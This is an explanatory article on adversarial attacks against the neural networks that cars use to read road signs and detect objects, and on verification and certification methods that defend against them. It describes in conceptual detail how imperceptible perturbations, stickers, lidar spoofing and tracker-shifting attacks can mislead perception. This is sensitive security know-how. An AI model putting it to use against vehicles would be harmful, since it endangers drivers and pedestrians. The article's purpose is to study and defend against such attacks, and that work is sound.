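# Security risks of neural networks in road traffic, and what research on imperceptible attacks offers to testing and certification

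## Neural networks in road traffic and how they can be attacked

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the name of a road sign, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules for telling a stop sign from a speed limit sign, by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of example pictures. Cars and roadside equipment now depend on such networks to read signs, find lanes and road users, and predict traffic. In 2013 researchers found that a network can give the wrong answer when a picture is changed too slightly for a person to notice. Much of the work since then has tried to establish how far that finding holds in a moving car on a real road.

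### What the networks do

Ordinary cars with systems that read round speed-limit signs have been on sale since 2008. Newer systems use neural networks and recognize many more kinds of sign. Some cars only show the recognized sign on the dashboard, while others use it to adjust their speed or stop. Lane detection traces the painted lines and gives the steering controller a curve to follow. Object detection draws a box around each vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian in the image and attaches a class and a confidence score. Distance estimation works out how far away those objects are, using one camera, a pair of cameras, or cameras combined with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses).

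Outside the car, networks attached to roadside cameras count vehicles, read number plates and flag stopped or wrong-way traffic. Forecasting networks use recent speeds and vehicle counts from many points on the road system to predict traffic over the next minutes or hours, for signal timing and route guidance. A manipulated forecast can send thousands of drivers into a queue, which is costly but rarely puts anyone at risk of being hit by a car. An error in the vehicle's own perception can injure someone within seconds. Most research on attacks against automated driving also targets perception. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", the security field's term for a survey, covered 53 papers and found that more than 86 per cent of the work targeted perception.

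### One frame, from lens to brakes

If a car's camera records 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels a little under half a metre between frames. The image sensor converts light from the scene into a grid of pixel values. The detector, a neural network, processes this grid and returns a list of boxes, each labelled as an object such as a car or a stop sign. In the usual design, it does not use information from earlier frames.

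The tracker links the detector's boxes from successive frames into tracks, each with a position and a velocity. For every tracked object, it predicts the position in the new frame, looks for a box that overlaps the prediction, and uses that box to correct its estimate. Detectors often make mistakes in single frames, so trackers use two thresholds to filter them out. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives the recommended settings for 30 frames a second. A new object must be detected in about 6 frames before it gets a track, and a track is deleted once its object has been missing for 60 frames. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 3 metres in 6 frames and 28 metres in 60.

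It is therefore hard for an attacker to make an object disappear. Fooling the detector in one frame, or even ten, does not affect the later stages of processing. Jia and colleagues calculated that an attack must succeed in at least 98 per cent of frames to delete an object's track, while the best road test they knew of had reached about 70 per cent. Even at 98 per cent, if frames failed independently, an attack would succeed in 60 consecutive frames only about three times in ten.

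The filter also has a weakness. If an error shifts the detector's box slightly instead of removing it, the tracker matches the shifted box to the old object and computes a false velocity from it. The track can then drift for up to two seconds after the detector has recovered. In tests on 20 clips of recorded driving video, shifting the box in three consecutive frames moved the track in nearly every case, while erasing it for three frames worked at most a quarter of the time. The tests used altered video files, assumed an attacker with full access to the detector, and did not cover the effect on a car's braking.

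After tracking, the prediction stage extends each track a few seconds into the future. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the controller turns the plan into steering angle and brake pressure. Many systems also merge the camera's objects with those from radar or lidar, a step called sensor fusion. Each step can absorb an error or enlarge it. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a later survey of 121 papers, graphs the conditions under which an error passes from one step to the next, such as whether it persists across frames, whether the attacked sensor outweighs the others in fusion, and whether the object is close enough for the planner to react. In one case, an attacker plants a false car in the lidar data. Modern sensors make it difficult to place the false car directly ahead, within about 5 metres. A false car that is further away and appears to move is more feasible,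 and it can also cause hard braking, because the prediction stage extends its course into the vehicle's path and the planner reacts to the predicted collision.

Most attacks alter something in front of the camera, such as a sign, the back of a vehicle or the road surface. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, 63 per cent of attacks worked this way. 28 per cent targeted the sensor directly, for example by shining light into the camera or sending false laser returns to the lidar. Only 11 per cent needed access to the car's software or to the training of the network. No paper in the survey presented an attack on prediction or planning, but *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) describes physical-world attacks that cause the planner to make needlessly cautious decisions.

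Some newer designs replace most of this chain with an end-to-end network, which maps sensor data directly to a path or a driving command. In 2022, Shen and colleagues still described such designs as demonstrations, since engineers find modular systems easier to debug and to constrain with fixed safety rules. A system without a separate tracker lacks the protection of the tracker's frame-counting thresholds. In simulator tests for *AD$^2$* (2026), perturbing only some of the frames significantly degraded the driving of end-to-end systems.

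### Why the road scene is exposed

An attacker can feed false data to a car without first breaking into its computer, as would usually be necessary with a bank. The car's camera records whatever stands beside a public road, and anyone who can reach the roadside can alter it. Because this involves no intrusion, the attack doesn't appear in the security log.

Carmakers install the same network weights in many cars, so a sign that fools one will tend to fool the others. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed on image datasets that a single, barely visible pattern changed a network's answer on most natural images, and that the same pattern also worked on networks of other designs. Commercial products differ more than that result suggests. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that some published attacks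 succeeded every time against certain functions of certain commercial systems, but that overall success was much lower than expected. A shared failure is therefore more likely within one maker's fleet than across all the cars on a road.

Drivers also have little time to react. At 50 km/h a car travels 14 metres in a second, which is roughly how long a driver needs to notice a problem and start braking. If a car brakes hard for no reason, the driver behind has no more than about a second to respond. The people at risk include pedestrians and cyclists, who never chose to rely on the system.

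If people overlook a change to a stop sign, it can stay in place for weeks, affect only the machines that read the sign, and still look fine to a crash investigator. For crude sabotage, unscrewing the sign is probably enough and takes no knowledge of neural networks, but a missing sign affects all drivers, and sooner or later someone reports it.

How much harm an error does also depends on whether a person is watching the road. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts automation into levels 0 to 5. At level 2, where Shen and colleagues place Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must always watch and be ready to take over. At level 3, the driver may look away under set conditions but must respond when the car signals them to take over. Level 4 needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and level 5 needs none anywhere. Some level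 4 services were already charging customers in 2022.

With driver assistance, a person who sees an ordinary stop sign can brake even if the car does not. The driver must be attentive and have enough time to react, however, and an imperceptible attack gives no warning that they need to step in. A driverless car has no driver to correct the output, so it has to rely on other equipment, such as radar, lidar or a stored map that already contains the stop sign. Driverless cars generally carry more of this equipment than assisted ones, so an attack that works on one type of car is weak evidence about the other.

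### What counts as an adversarial example

Write *f* for the network, *x* for an input that it handles correctly, and *d* for a change to that input, the perturbation. The changed input *x* + *d* is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+d) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert d \rVert \le e .$$

The first condition is that the output changes. The second is that the change to the input is no larger than *e*, where the double bars stand for some measure of size.

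Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on how it is measured. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and searched for the smallest *d* that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) instead limited the largest change to any single pixel. This limit is easy to relate to a camera, because a digital image often stores only 256 levels of brightness per pixel and any change finer than one level disappears when the camera stores the picture. In one of their examples, the limit was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in such an image, and the image classifier GoogLeNet still changed its answer.

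A detector outputs a list of objects. A *hiding attack* removes a real object from this list, and an *appearing attack* adds an object that is not in the scene.

The bound *e* is an imperfect stand-in for what people can see. In *TrISec*, Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018) altered the image of a stop sign until a classifier labelled it a 60 km/h limit. Partway through, the altered image passed their test for correlation with the original, but the noise was still plainly visible. They had to add a second measure, structural similarity, to remove the noise.

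Adversarial attacks are older than deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to studies from 2004, in which a few well-chosen changes to the words of an email got it past a spam filter. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in 2013 for their work on deep networks, in which they also made a car classifier stop recognising cars. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues made such examples quick to compute. In 2017 one group argued that they posed no threat to object detection in automated vehicles, but by the end of 2018 others had demonstrated attacks on camera detectors using physical objects. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against the sign recognition in a commercial car. The latest work attacks networks that do the whole driving task, as in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks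 on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), and driving models that combine images with language, as in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026).

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Calling a network "vulnerable" means little without a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For a car, the attacker's goals are the easiest part to list: causing a collision, making the car break a traffic rule, or leaving it stuck in the road.

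In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the network's internals, including its weights. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can at best try inputs and observe the outputs, though Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker knows something, such as what task the system performs and that its inputs are pixels. Two thirds of the attacks in the survey by Shen and colleagues were white-box and only 9 per cent black-box; the rest assumed partial knowledge. Few real attackers would have a carmaker's weights, so white-box results overstate what an attacker at the roadside without that access could do. White-box tests are still useful because they measure a system against the worst-case opponent, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

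In a *transfer attack*, the attacker develops the attack on one network and uses it against another that they cannot inspect. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on pairs of small networks for handwritten digits, and between 2 and 87 per cent of the examples still caused errors, depending on the pair. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it is an easy test, and only three of the eight defence papers in the survey by Shen and colleagues included a harder one.

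A *digital attack* changes data inside the computer, such as the pixel values in a file. A *physical attack* changes the scene or the light that reaches the sensor. Unlike a digital attack, it must keep working as distance, viewing angle and lighting change.

Reported success rates also refer to different things. *Model-level success* is a wrong output from the network. *System-level success* is a wrong display or manoeuvre by the vehicle, and the tracker's 60-frame threshold shows how much the two can differ. In Shen and colleagues' survey, only about a quarter of the papers tested anything at system level, and for camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7 per cent. *Closed-loop tests*, in which the vehicle's actions change what its sensors detect next, are more informative. A car that slows down before a doubtful sign captures more frames of it, which a recorded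 video cannot reproduce.

### Imperceptible or inconspicuous

An *imperceptible attack* uses a perturbation that people cannot see because it is too small, too brief or, like infrared light, outside human vision. An *inconspicuous attack* uses one that people can see but mistake for something ordinary. In their guide, Vassilev and colleagues describe changes that are "imperceptible or innocuous" to humans, which covers both. The black and white stickers in one well-known road-sign experiment were inconspicuous because they could pass for vandalism.

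Some attacks are harder to classify. For example, a stop sign might have faint grey marks that look like the shadow of a branch. A driver who has the sign in view for three seconds does not notice them, but a pedestrian who stops underneath sees them and assumes there is a tree. The workable test is whether someone with normal eyesight, looking straight at the sign from an ordinary distance, can see the marks. In this case they can, so the attack is inconspicuous rather than imperceptible, even though the driver missed the marks.

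The distinction matters in practice because an inspector who knows what to look for can find the marks but cannot see infrared light. It also matters for the mathematics, because a shadow-like mark can change a patch of pixels by far more than one step of brightness, in which case results for a small bound *e* do not cover it.

### Accident, attack and the word "certified"

Snow, grime, low sun or a branch can accidentally hide a stop sign from a detector, and safety engineers can estimate from driving data how often that happens. Security must also account for attackers, who search for an input that makes the detector fail, however rare that input is in ordinary traffic. Szegedy and colleagues showed the difference between random and deliberate disturbances using handwritten digits. When they added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, about half were still classified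 correctly. Tailored changes about one sixteenth as strong caused every digit to be misclassified, a weakness that tests based on random disturbance would have missed.

Yet the shadow-like marks belong to both fields. The network makes the same error whether the marks come from a tree, which is a safety matter, or a person put them there, which is a security matter. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary flaws such as inaccuracy out of their taxonomy, which is sensible for a guide to attacks, but a carmaker has to deal with both ordinary flaws and attacks.

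"Certified" has two unrelated meanings here. One refers to a *robustness certificate*, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated set changes the network's output for a particular input. For an input *x* and a network *f*, this means that *f*(*x* + *d*) = *f*(*x*) for every perturbation *d* up to size *e*. Randomised smoothing, a leading method, adds random noise to the input and takes the most likely answer. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it typically yields a guarantee for only some of the test images.

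*Type approval* is an authority's decision that a vehicle type meets the rules for sale. It does not cover every possible perturbation of a camera image. An approved car can contain networks for which nobody has computed a certificate, and having a certificate for every picture in a network's test set does not mean that an authority has approved the car it is used in.

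## Theory: why small changes alter a network's output, and what can be proved

Researchers still disagree about why a change too small to see can alter a network's output. Two explanations have serious evidence, and both can be true. The second suggests that making a network robust may require sacrificing some accuracy. Guarantees about a particular network can be proved rigorously, but they are narrow. The best-known one does not cover an ordinary sticker on a sign.

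### Many small changes add up

The simplest classifier is linear: it multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one reads a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and a positive total means "stop sign". An attacker moves every value by 2/255, two steps of brightness, upwards or downwards depending on the sign of its weight, so that each change pushes the total the same way. If the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.02, the total shifts by

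$$3072 \times \frac{2}{255} \times 0.02 \approx 0.48 .$$

The network now classifies an image that had scored 0.3 as a stop sign as something else. A change of 1.25/255 per value would have been enough.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general form. With *n* inputs, a mean absolute weight *m* and a limit *e* on each change, the score can move by *e* × *m* × *n*. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, while the number of pixels keeps growing. (Weights usually shrink as inputs multiply, so the real growth is slower than the formula suggests.)

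Random noise doesn't have this effect, because its positive and negative contributions to the score mostly cancel. If every weight in the example has size 0.02, random changes of 2/255 typically shift the score by about 0.009, roughly 55 times less than aligned changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on randomly disturbed digits to see whether it would learn to resist tailored changes. It still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of digits with tailored changes, about as many as a network with no such training.

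Their best evidence comes from an exactly linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Tailored changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99 per cent. People can see changes of that size but still read the digits easily. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that a small perturbation is enough to change a linear classifier's decision when the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. In the stop-sign example, the score is 0.3 and the weight vector's length is about 1.1, so the image lies only 0.3/1.1, or 0.27, from the decision boundary. For comparison, an all-white image has length 55.

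Deep networks consist largely of linear parts but are not linear overall. The most common non-linear part, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are close enough to linear around an image for the same arithmetic to apply. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) checked that assumption by calculating exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to the next along a line between two inputs, and found that it failed on several networks. They also found that networks trained for provable robustness were more nearly linear than ordinary ones, which is hard to explain if linearity causes the vulnerability. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports further experiments that support the linear account, but also notes that some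 linear classifiers don't have the problem at all.

The arithmetic therefore explains how an invisible change can have a large effect, but not why training so often produces weights that make this easy.

### Patterns that people do not see

One explanation is that networks rely on patterns that do predict the correct label but that small changes can disrupt. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any number computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation allowed. The shape of an ear is useful and robust. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats may be useful but not robust, because a tiny change to the image can reverse its correlation with the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour robust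 features over other useful ones.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each training picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class they had chosen, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, such as an obvious dog marked "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

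The new network got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. In a harsher version, all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so the features people recognise always pointed to the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7 per cent. The perturbations were its only source of correct information, so they must contain patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs.

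This would explain transfer attacks, because networks trained on similar pictures will tend to learn the same hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The better a design learned from them, the more often attacks built on the original network also fooled a normally trained network of that design. Two carmakers that train on similar photographs of signs might also share a weakness, though the experiment does not show how large it would be.

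If this explanation is right, collecting more road photographs of the same kind won't remove the problem, because the hidden patterns are predictive in those too. But the explanation is probably incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues point to adversarial examples, built by another researcher, that do not exploit such patterns, and they accept that there may be other causes.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

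If the hidden patterns help, a network that does not use them should make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that this happens in an artificial problem simple enough to work through by hand, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018).

Suppose each example has a label, +1 or −1, and one input that equals the label 95 per cent of the time. The other 10,000 inputs are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean only 0.03 from zero, in the direction of the label. Each of these is a poor predictor of the label on its own, but the sign of their average is correct more than 99.8 per cent of the time. If an attacker moves every input by 0.06 away from the label, the means of these 10,000 inputs shift to 0.03 on the wrong side of zero, and the sign of their average is wrong more than 99.8 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses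 only the first input stays at 95 per cent accuracy, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

No classifier escapes the choice. If *p* is the reliability of the strong input, Tsipras and colleagues showed that

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-\text{standard accuracy}) .$$

When *p* is 0.95, a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on clean data can be at most 19 per cent accurate under attack. If its accuracy on clean data is 96 per cent, the limit rises to 76 per cent.

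It is an open question how far this applies to road signs. The theorem depends on data in which no input feature is both robust and almost perfectly reliable, and the shape and lettering of a stop sign were designed to be both. Ilyas and colleagues describe another artificial problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate but not robust. Recognizing road signs may well be a problem of this kind. On real image datasets, Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy on clean pictures fell as they trained networks against stronger perturbations, except when training pictures were scarce. They showed this loss only for the methods and datasets they used, so better methods might avoid it.

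### Proving that no small change works

Finding an adversarial example proves that a small change to an input can make the network fail. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) found in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that changing a few pixels in a picture of a traffic light made YOLO, a widely used object detector, misread it. Their search needed no knowledge of the network and took less than a second. They note that a real car would use other sensors before acting.

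A search that finds no successful attack is harder to interpret. Their search would settle whether one exists if it ran to completion, but they concede that this may be impractical, so it stops at a time limit. Formal verification tries to answer the same question by reasoning about every permitted change at once.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how. Let the inputs be *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, and let

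$$h_1=\max(0,\;2x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\quad s=h_1-h_2-0.3 .$$

The score *s* is 0.3, and a positive score means "stop sign". Can the score drop to zero or below if each input may change by up to 0.15?

*Bound-based* verification calculates the range of values possible at each step of the network. The first input lies between 0.45 and 0.75 and the second between 0.25 and 0.55, so *h*₁ lies between 0.35 and 1.25 and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.5. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0.35 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.45. Since this is negative, the method has proved nothing. It hasn't found an attack either, because the calculation combined the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂, and these require different values of *x*₁ (0.45 and 0.75).

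*Exact* verification checks each case separately. The first neuron is always on within these ranges. The second is on when *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, and the score simplifies to *x*₁ − 0.3, which is never below 0.15. When the second neuron is off, the score is 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.3, which is never below 0.05. The score is positive in both cases, which proves that no change of up to 0.15 can make it negative. With a limit of 0.2, the inputs *x*₁ = 0.4 and *x*₂ = 0.6 are a counterexample, because they give a score of −0.1.

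In exact verification, every neuron that might be on or off doubles the number of cases to check, so fifty such neurons give about a million billion cases. The best current tools therefore use a method called branch and bound. They start with tighter bounds that account for which inputs the neurons share, and split into cases only where those bounds are too loose to decide.

In *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020) call the largest limit at which no change alters the network's decision the maximum safe radius. In the tiny network it is 1/6, or about 0.167. They estimate it by dividing the score by the steepest rate at which the score changes between the original input and any other input in the neighbourhood. Within 0.2 of the original input that rate is 2, so the estimate is 0.3/2 = 0.15, which is below the true value. The estimate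 is guaranteed not to exceed the true value only if the search has found the steepest rate.

### What verification tools could handle in 2026

In 2020 Xu and colleagues wrote that tools based on constraint solving could handle only a few hundred hidden neurons. Verification tools have since handled much larger networks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run them on the same problems, with a time limit for each case and cloud computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest image classifier, VGG16, has 138 million weights, and the tool proved all 18 cases set for it. Some of those cases allowed changes to only a single pixel, which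 made them easier than the network's size suggests.

The results on the traffic-sign benchmark were very different. It uses three networks with between 0.9 and 1.8 million weights, trained on German signs in 43 classes. Two of them classify about 95 to 96 per cent of ordinary German test images correctly, and the third about 82 per cent. For each network, the benchmark tests three randomly chosen images at five limits on the change to each pixel (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently in brightness levels out of 255). This gives 45 cases, with up to eight minutes allowed for each.

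No tool produced a proof for any of the cases. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 cases and left nine undecided. The runner-up found counterexamples in 22 cases, and a third tool in one.

The 45 cases come from only nine images, and a counterexample at a limit of 3 also counts at 5, 10 and 15, so the result does not mean that 80 per cent of signs are vulnerable. The networks are also unusual because they are binarised, meaning that they store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory and power. Their internal signals jump between those two values, where an ordinary network's would change gradually. These jumps probably make it easier for small input changes to alter the output, and harder to prove limits on that change. The result still shows that networks a hundred times smaller than VGG16 can be highly accurate on a sign dataset and have no provable robustness.

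Networks are much easier to verify when their designers train them for it, but they are also less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report the results of trying to verify six such classifiers on 10,000 test images each. The table shows the three of standard width.

| Test images | Largest change per value | Correct on clean images | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
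| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The ordinary network that Ilyas and colleagues trained classified 95.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its design was different, so the gap in accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of the guarantee, but a sign reader that is wrong two times in five is too inaccurate to use in a vehicle. Proofs can also take a long time. Across all six classifiers, about one in twenty attempts was still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

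Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, in a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, gave none. Using a proof in a safety case would require some independent check on the program that produced it. The competition's organisers have a long-term goal of getting tools to output proofs that others can verify.

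### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the size problem by treating the network as a black box. It gives a guarantee for a new classifier built on top of the network, and it works in four steps.

First, make many copies of the image and add random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Next, run the network on every copy and count the answers. The most frequent one, say "stop sign", is the smoothed classifier's answer. Then use the count to work out a cautious lower estimate *p* of the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer. Finally, if *p* is above one half, calculate the radius

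$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. No perturbation shorter than *R* can change the smoothed answer. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published this form of the guarantee in 2019.

The formula has a geometric explanation. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and perturbing the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies labelled "stop sign" from the rest, and the perturbation moves the cloud straight towards it. If 99 per cent of the cloud lies on the correct side, its centre is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, so the perturbation must move the cloud that far before "stop sign" loses its majority.

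With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image, each value can change by 0.58/√3072 ≈ 0.0105, or 2.7/255. This is a respectable guarantee against faint changes across the whole picture.

A sticker on the sign that covers a tenth of the pixels and changes each of their values by 0.5 alters about 307 values. The length of this perturbation is √(307 × 0.25) ≈ 8.8, fifteen times the radius. Taking more samples barely helps. Even if the network classified 100,000 noisy copies the same way, the radius at 99.9 per cent confidence would be about 0.95. For the radius to cover the perturbation with *p* still at 0.99, σ would have to be about 3.8, nearly four times the full range from black to white, and no network could recognise a sign under that much noise.

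Ordinary changes in light also fall outside. Brightening the whole image by a tenth of the range is a change of length 5.5, although a driver would hardly notice it.

The guarantee is also statistical, because there is a small chance that the estimate of *p* was too high. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a car that runs the original network once per frame does not have this guarantee. At 30 frames a second, classifying a thousand noisy copies of each frame would require 30,000 runs of the network every second.

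### Certificates against stickers

A sticker changes few pixels but may change them completely, so a certificate against stickers has to limit the area of the change but allow any pixel values within it. PatchCleanser, a method from 2021, provides such a certificate by covering parts of the image.

The designer specifies the largest patch to guard against and chooses a set of masks so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it sits. The system then classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, the system returns that answer, which is safe because at least one of them came from an image with the patch hidden.

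If the answers disagree, the system tests each minority answer by keeping its mask in place and adding every other mask in turn. If the first mask hides the patch, the patch stays hidden whatever the second mask covers, and all the answers match. If the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks will hide it, and the wrong answer will change. The system accepts a minority answer only if it stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise returns the majority answer.

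The certificate follows from a check on the clean image. If the network gives the correct label under each mask alone and under every pair of masks, no patch of the stated size can make the system return a different label, whatever the patch looks like and however well its maker knows the defence. With 36 masks, the check takes 36 runs with one mask and 630 with two. The check fails when two masks together hide too much of the sign, for instance the "8" in "80".

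The masks are chosen for one patch of limited size, so the certificate doesn't cover a larger sticker or several stickers spread across the sign. It also doesn't cover a shadow or beam of light that falls on the whole sign, or the faint all-over change that smoothing handles. If the system works on the full camera frame, coverage also depends on distance. Halving the distance to a sign doubles the width of a sticker in the picture and quadruples its area, so a patch within the limit at 40 metres may exceed it at 20.

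### Detectors, camera movement and light

The certificates discussed so far concern one label for one image, but a car's detector returns a list of boxes, so any proof about it first needs a definition of failure. The main detection benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026 uses a cut-down version of YOLO that takes 52×52-pixel images. A case counts as proved if, for every permitted change to the pixels, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 cases, and no tool found a counterexample in the other six.

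Such a proof rules out hiding attacks within the pixel limit but not appearing attacks, because extra boxes are allowed. The benchmark's description also sets no limit on how far the surviving box may shift, and in tests by Jia and colleagues, small shifts in a few frames sent a tracker off course.

A second set of detection problems, named after a Chinese traffic-sign dataset, gave less reassuring results. Four tools settled all 39 cases and found counterexamples in 28. The tools could finish because only two numbers could vary in each case.

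Physical changes are usually handled the same way. Rotating a camera slightly alters almost every pixel, often by a lot, so a limit on pixel changes describes the rotation poorly. But the angle is a single number, and a verifier can check every angle in a range. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a camera moving through indoor scenes. Its designers calculated the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and the tools had to determine whether the classifier's answer stays the same for every image between those values. Three tools proved 93 of the 100 cases and refuted six.

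The movements are tiny, though. The designers' examples are a hundredth of a millimetre and a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. A car at 50 km/h covers a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a millionth of a second, far less than the time between two camera frames. The method also treats the pixels as if they varied independently, so it includes many images that no camera could produce, which makes proofs for larger movements harder.

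When a change has no simple formula, designers can train a separate network, called a generator, to produce it. In one benchmark, the generator draws slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks that a classifier still reads them correctly. Six tools settled all 72 cases, 64 of them with proofs. In a benchmark closer to driving, the generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, based on the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the network being tested estimates the distance roughly correctly from the image throughout a small range of all five values. The two best tools each found 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples in 21 cases.

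A proof of this kind covers every image that the generator can produce within the range, but no others. It does not cover wet roads at night, or vehicles with a printed pattern on the back, unless the generator learned to produce them in training.

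## Experiments on image and sensor datasets

Proofs cover only some networks and some kinds of change to the input, so most of the evidence on attacks comes from altering many test inputs and counting the errors. Researchers use public collections of photographs to test road sign recognition, and archives of speed and flow readings to test traffic forecasts.

### The standard experiment

This research repeatedly uses two collections of sign pictures. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 51,839 pictures in 43 classes. The LISA dataset has more than 7,000 examples of 47 types of US sign, but attack research often uses a version with 6,834 pictures of the 16 most frequent types. The pictures are labelled only with the name of the sign, so these experiments test classification but not finding the sign in a street scene.

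Researchers usually shrink every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. If a sign is 75 cm wide and fills the picture, each pixel covers more than 2 cm of it, and finer details disappear. The researchers train a network on three quarters or more of the pictures and check its accuracy on the rest. Then they perturb the test pictures and run the network again.

An attack's success rate is the share of perturbed pictures that fool the network, but researchers count it in more than one way. Suppose an attacker wants a network to read 100 altered stop signs as 45 mph limits. The network reads 40 of them as "45", 30 as "yield" and 30 correctly. The targeted success rate is 40 per cent, although the network misread 70 signs. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) use the targeted rate in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* and warn that a rate of zero does not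 mean the network still reads the signs correctly.

### Measuring what people can see

Most experiments limit the perturbation by its total length or by the largest change to any pixel. Another common measure is the number of changed pixels. None of these measures depends on where in the image the changes are, although their location greatly affects how noticeable they are to people.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, show this with a photograph of a room. They changed ten pixels by a fixed amount, once on a cluttered desk and once on a plain black bag on the floor. The two changes are equal by all three measures, but the one on the desk is hard to find even for someone looking for it, while anyone with normal eyesight can see the one on the bag. Busy surroundings hide small differences, an effect vision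 researchers call contrast masking.

Luo and colleagues proposed dividing each pixel's change by the standard deviation of the nine pixels in the block around it, and adding up the results:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{|d_i|}{s_i} .$$

If each of the ten pixels changes by 0.1 and the local deviation is 0.2 on the desk but 0.02 on the bag, the score is 5 for the desk and 50 for the bag. By this measure, changes to a road sign are hard to hide because much of its face is flat colour.

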